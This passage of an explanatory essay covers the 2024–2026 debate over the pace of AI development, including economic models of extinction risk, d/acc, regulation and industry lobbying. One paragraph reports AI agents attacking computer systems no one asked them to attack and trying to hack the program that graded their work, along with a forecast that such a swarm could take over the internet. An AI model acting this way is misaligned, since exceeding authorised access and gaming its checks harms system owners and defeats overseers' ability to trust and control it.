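The Stanford economist Charles Jones treats AI mainly as a source of wealth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep what it has gained. Jones assumes that people now value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year.

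Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 10 per cent gain in consumption then only just makes up for a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If another dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone who has become ten times richer, society should use AI for 40 years, which would make people about 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If that dollar is worth only a hundredth as much, society should stop after about four and a half years, when people would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a risk of about 4 per cent.

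If AI also lets people live longer, a much greater risk is worth taking, as Bostrom notes in his summary of the paper. Extra possessions matter less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life are the same sort of good that extinction takes away. Andreessen's promise that goods will become as cheap as pencils is therefore a much weaker reason to take the risk than his promise of cures.

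In Jones's model, safety research cannot lower the yearly risk, and stopping is the only protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 case for speed assumes that societies can buy safety. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on staying alive, so faster growth could let them afford enough protection sooner. In Bostrom's summary, this can improve the odds of long-run survival even if it raises the risk in the near term. This is probably the best formal argument for acceleration, but it works only if the wealth arrives before the danger, which may not happen if AI improves much faster than the economy grows.

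### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin replied to Andreessen's manifesto six weeks later with the essay *My techno-optimism*. Buterin agrees that most technology does good and that delaying it does serious harm, but thinks AI needs special care because it could replace humans as the most intelligent beings on the planet. He calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" but also for "decentralised" and "democratic".

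Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is hard to hack. These largely avoid the break-even calculation's trade-off between saving lives now and being safer later. Good air filters, for example, help protect people from an engineered virus and also reduce the spread of flu. In 2025 he added an emergency fallback in which governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

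It can be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Cryptographers can use the discovery to design stronger codes, but an attacker who improved on it could read secrets. Whether it helps defence depends on who learns of it first and how quickly everyone else can replace their software.

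Another argument for caution comes from some supporters of speed, who think that going too fast can slow AI down. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Nuclear power shows how this can happen. Andreessen blames "bad ideas" for holding back fission, but accidents helped to spread those ideas. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and soon closed all its reactors. A serious accident could likewise delay AI far longer than a few months of testing would.

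### Incumbents, governments and rivals

Accelerationists also argue that even a delay that looks worthwhile in theory would go wrong in practice. They complain, for example, that regulation protects big companies. If every AI developer had to spend $20 million a year on audits, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank would have to close. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups.

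Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, finds this hard to accept from Andreessen, who has sat on the board of Meta for years. But critics who support regulation share some of the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei decide how fast AI should advance while Anthropic is in the lead, and Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks a slower pace would benefit the leading companies even if they are sincere. A company can profit from a rule that also saves lives, so these motives don't show that the rule is bad, but they are a good reason for somebody else to write it. Lawmakers can also exempt developers whose models are far from the frontier, although small models can be dangerous too.

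Another objection to a worldwide delay is that only a very powerful authority could enforce it. Bostrom's long list of ways that a pause could backfire includes a drift towards totalitarian control. He also warns that an exemption for national security could move AI research into the military, where the public would know less about it. The objection is weaker against a short wait with outside inspectors, which needs much less power to enforce than a permanent ban.

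The objection about rivals is the most difficult. Suppose one country's launch carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and a year's delay would cut this to 8 per cent. If a careless rival used the year to launch first, the risk would be 20 per cent. If the rival has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, the delay raises the total risk from 10 to 11.6 per cent. Delaying lowers the risk only if that chance is below about 17 per cent, or if the rival agrees to wait too.

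Companies face the same problem with one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly agree that they may soon have to slow down, but that none of them can risk doing it alone. Like Verdon's "accelerate or die", this is a reason not to slow down alone, but it strengthens the case for a law binding every company, which most accelerationists oppose.

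### The dispute over pacing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) quotes them as saying that the world "lacks" these tools.

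Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development on 12 September, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The incident is good evidence that agents can misbehave in this way, but the forecast is Amodei's judgement. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace.

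On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". On the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

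If AI would end all deaths on arrival and Amodei's wait postponed this by its full length, roughly 10 to 15 million more people would die. To break even, the wait would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.12 to 0.18 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, both figures fall to a tenth. The first waits would probably lead to fewer deaths still, because the speed limit would not stop doctors and biologists from using the new model in the meantime. But over five generations of models, the waits could delay the last one by 300 to 450 days.

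Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait for itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI development, and has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that fears losing its lead might well accept a longer delay under a law that bound everyone than it would adopt alone.

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, rejects the plan. He told CBS News that fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In September he answered the companies that they could avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He saw no need to suspend antitrust law "so you can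 form a cartel", and preferred to hold them accountable through product liability. In November he called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", arguing that big labs can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models cannot.

Liability works well for ordinary harms, and the European Union will apply strict liability to software from 9 December. But it works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody would be alive to sue after human extinction. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion.

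Andreessen opposes regulation, and his firm helped to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on US elections). *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that it started with $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favour stricter rules. By July 2026, AI super PACs backed by the firm were trying to block state laws on AI, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, adds that much of Leading the Future's money came from an OpenAI executive or OpenAI investors, although OpenAI's leaders now ask for limits.

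Leading the Future and its rival Public First together spent $21.3 million on one candidate in New York, Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI. He lost his primary in June. The industry did worse in the general election. White reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that crypto and AI super PACs together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November and spent $74.7 million on the losing sides. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The results are weak evidence of what voters think about the pace of AI, because they also reflect the fortunes of the parties and the candidates, but they do suggest that money alone will not settle the question in favour of Andreessen's side. In the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay,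 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but no new law followed.
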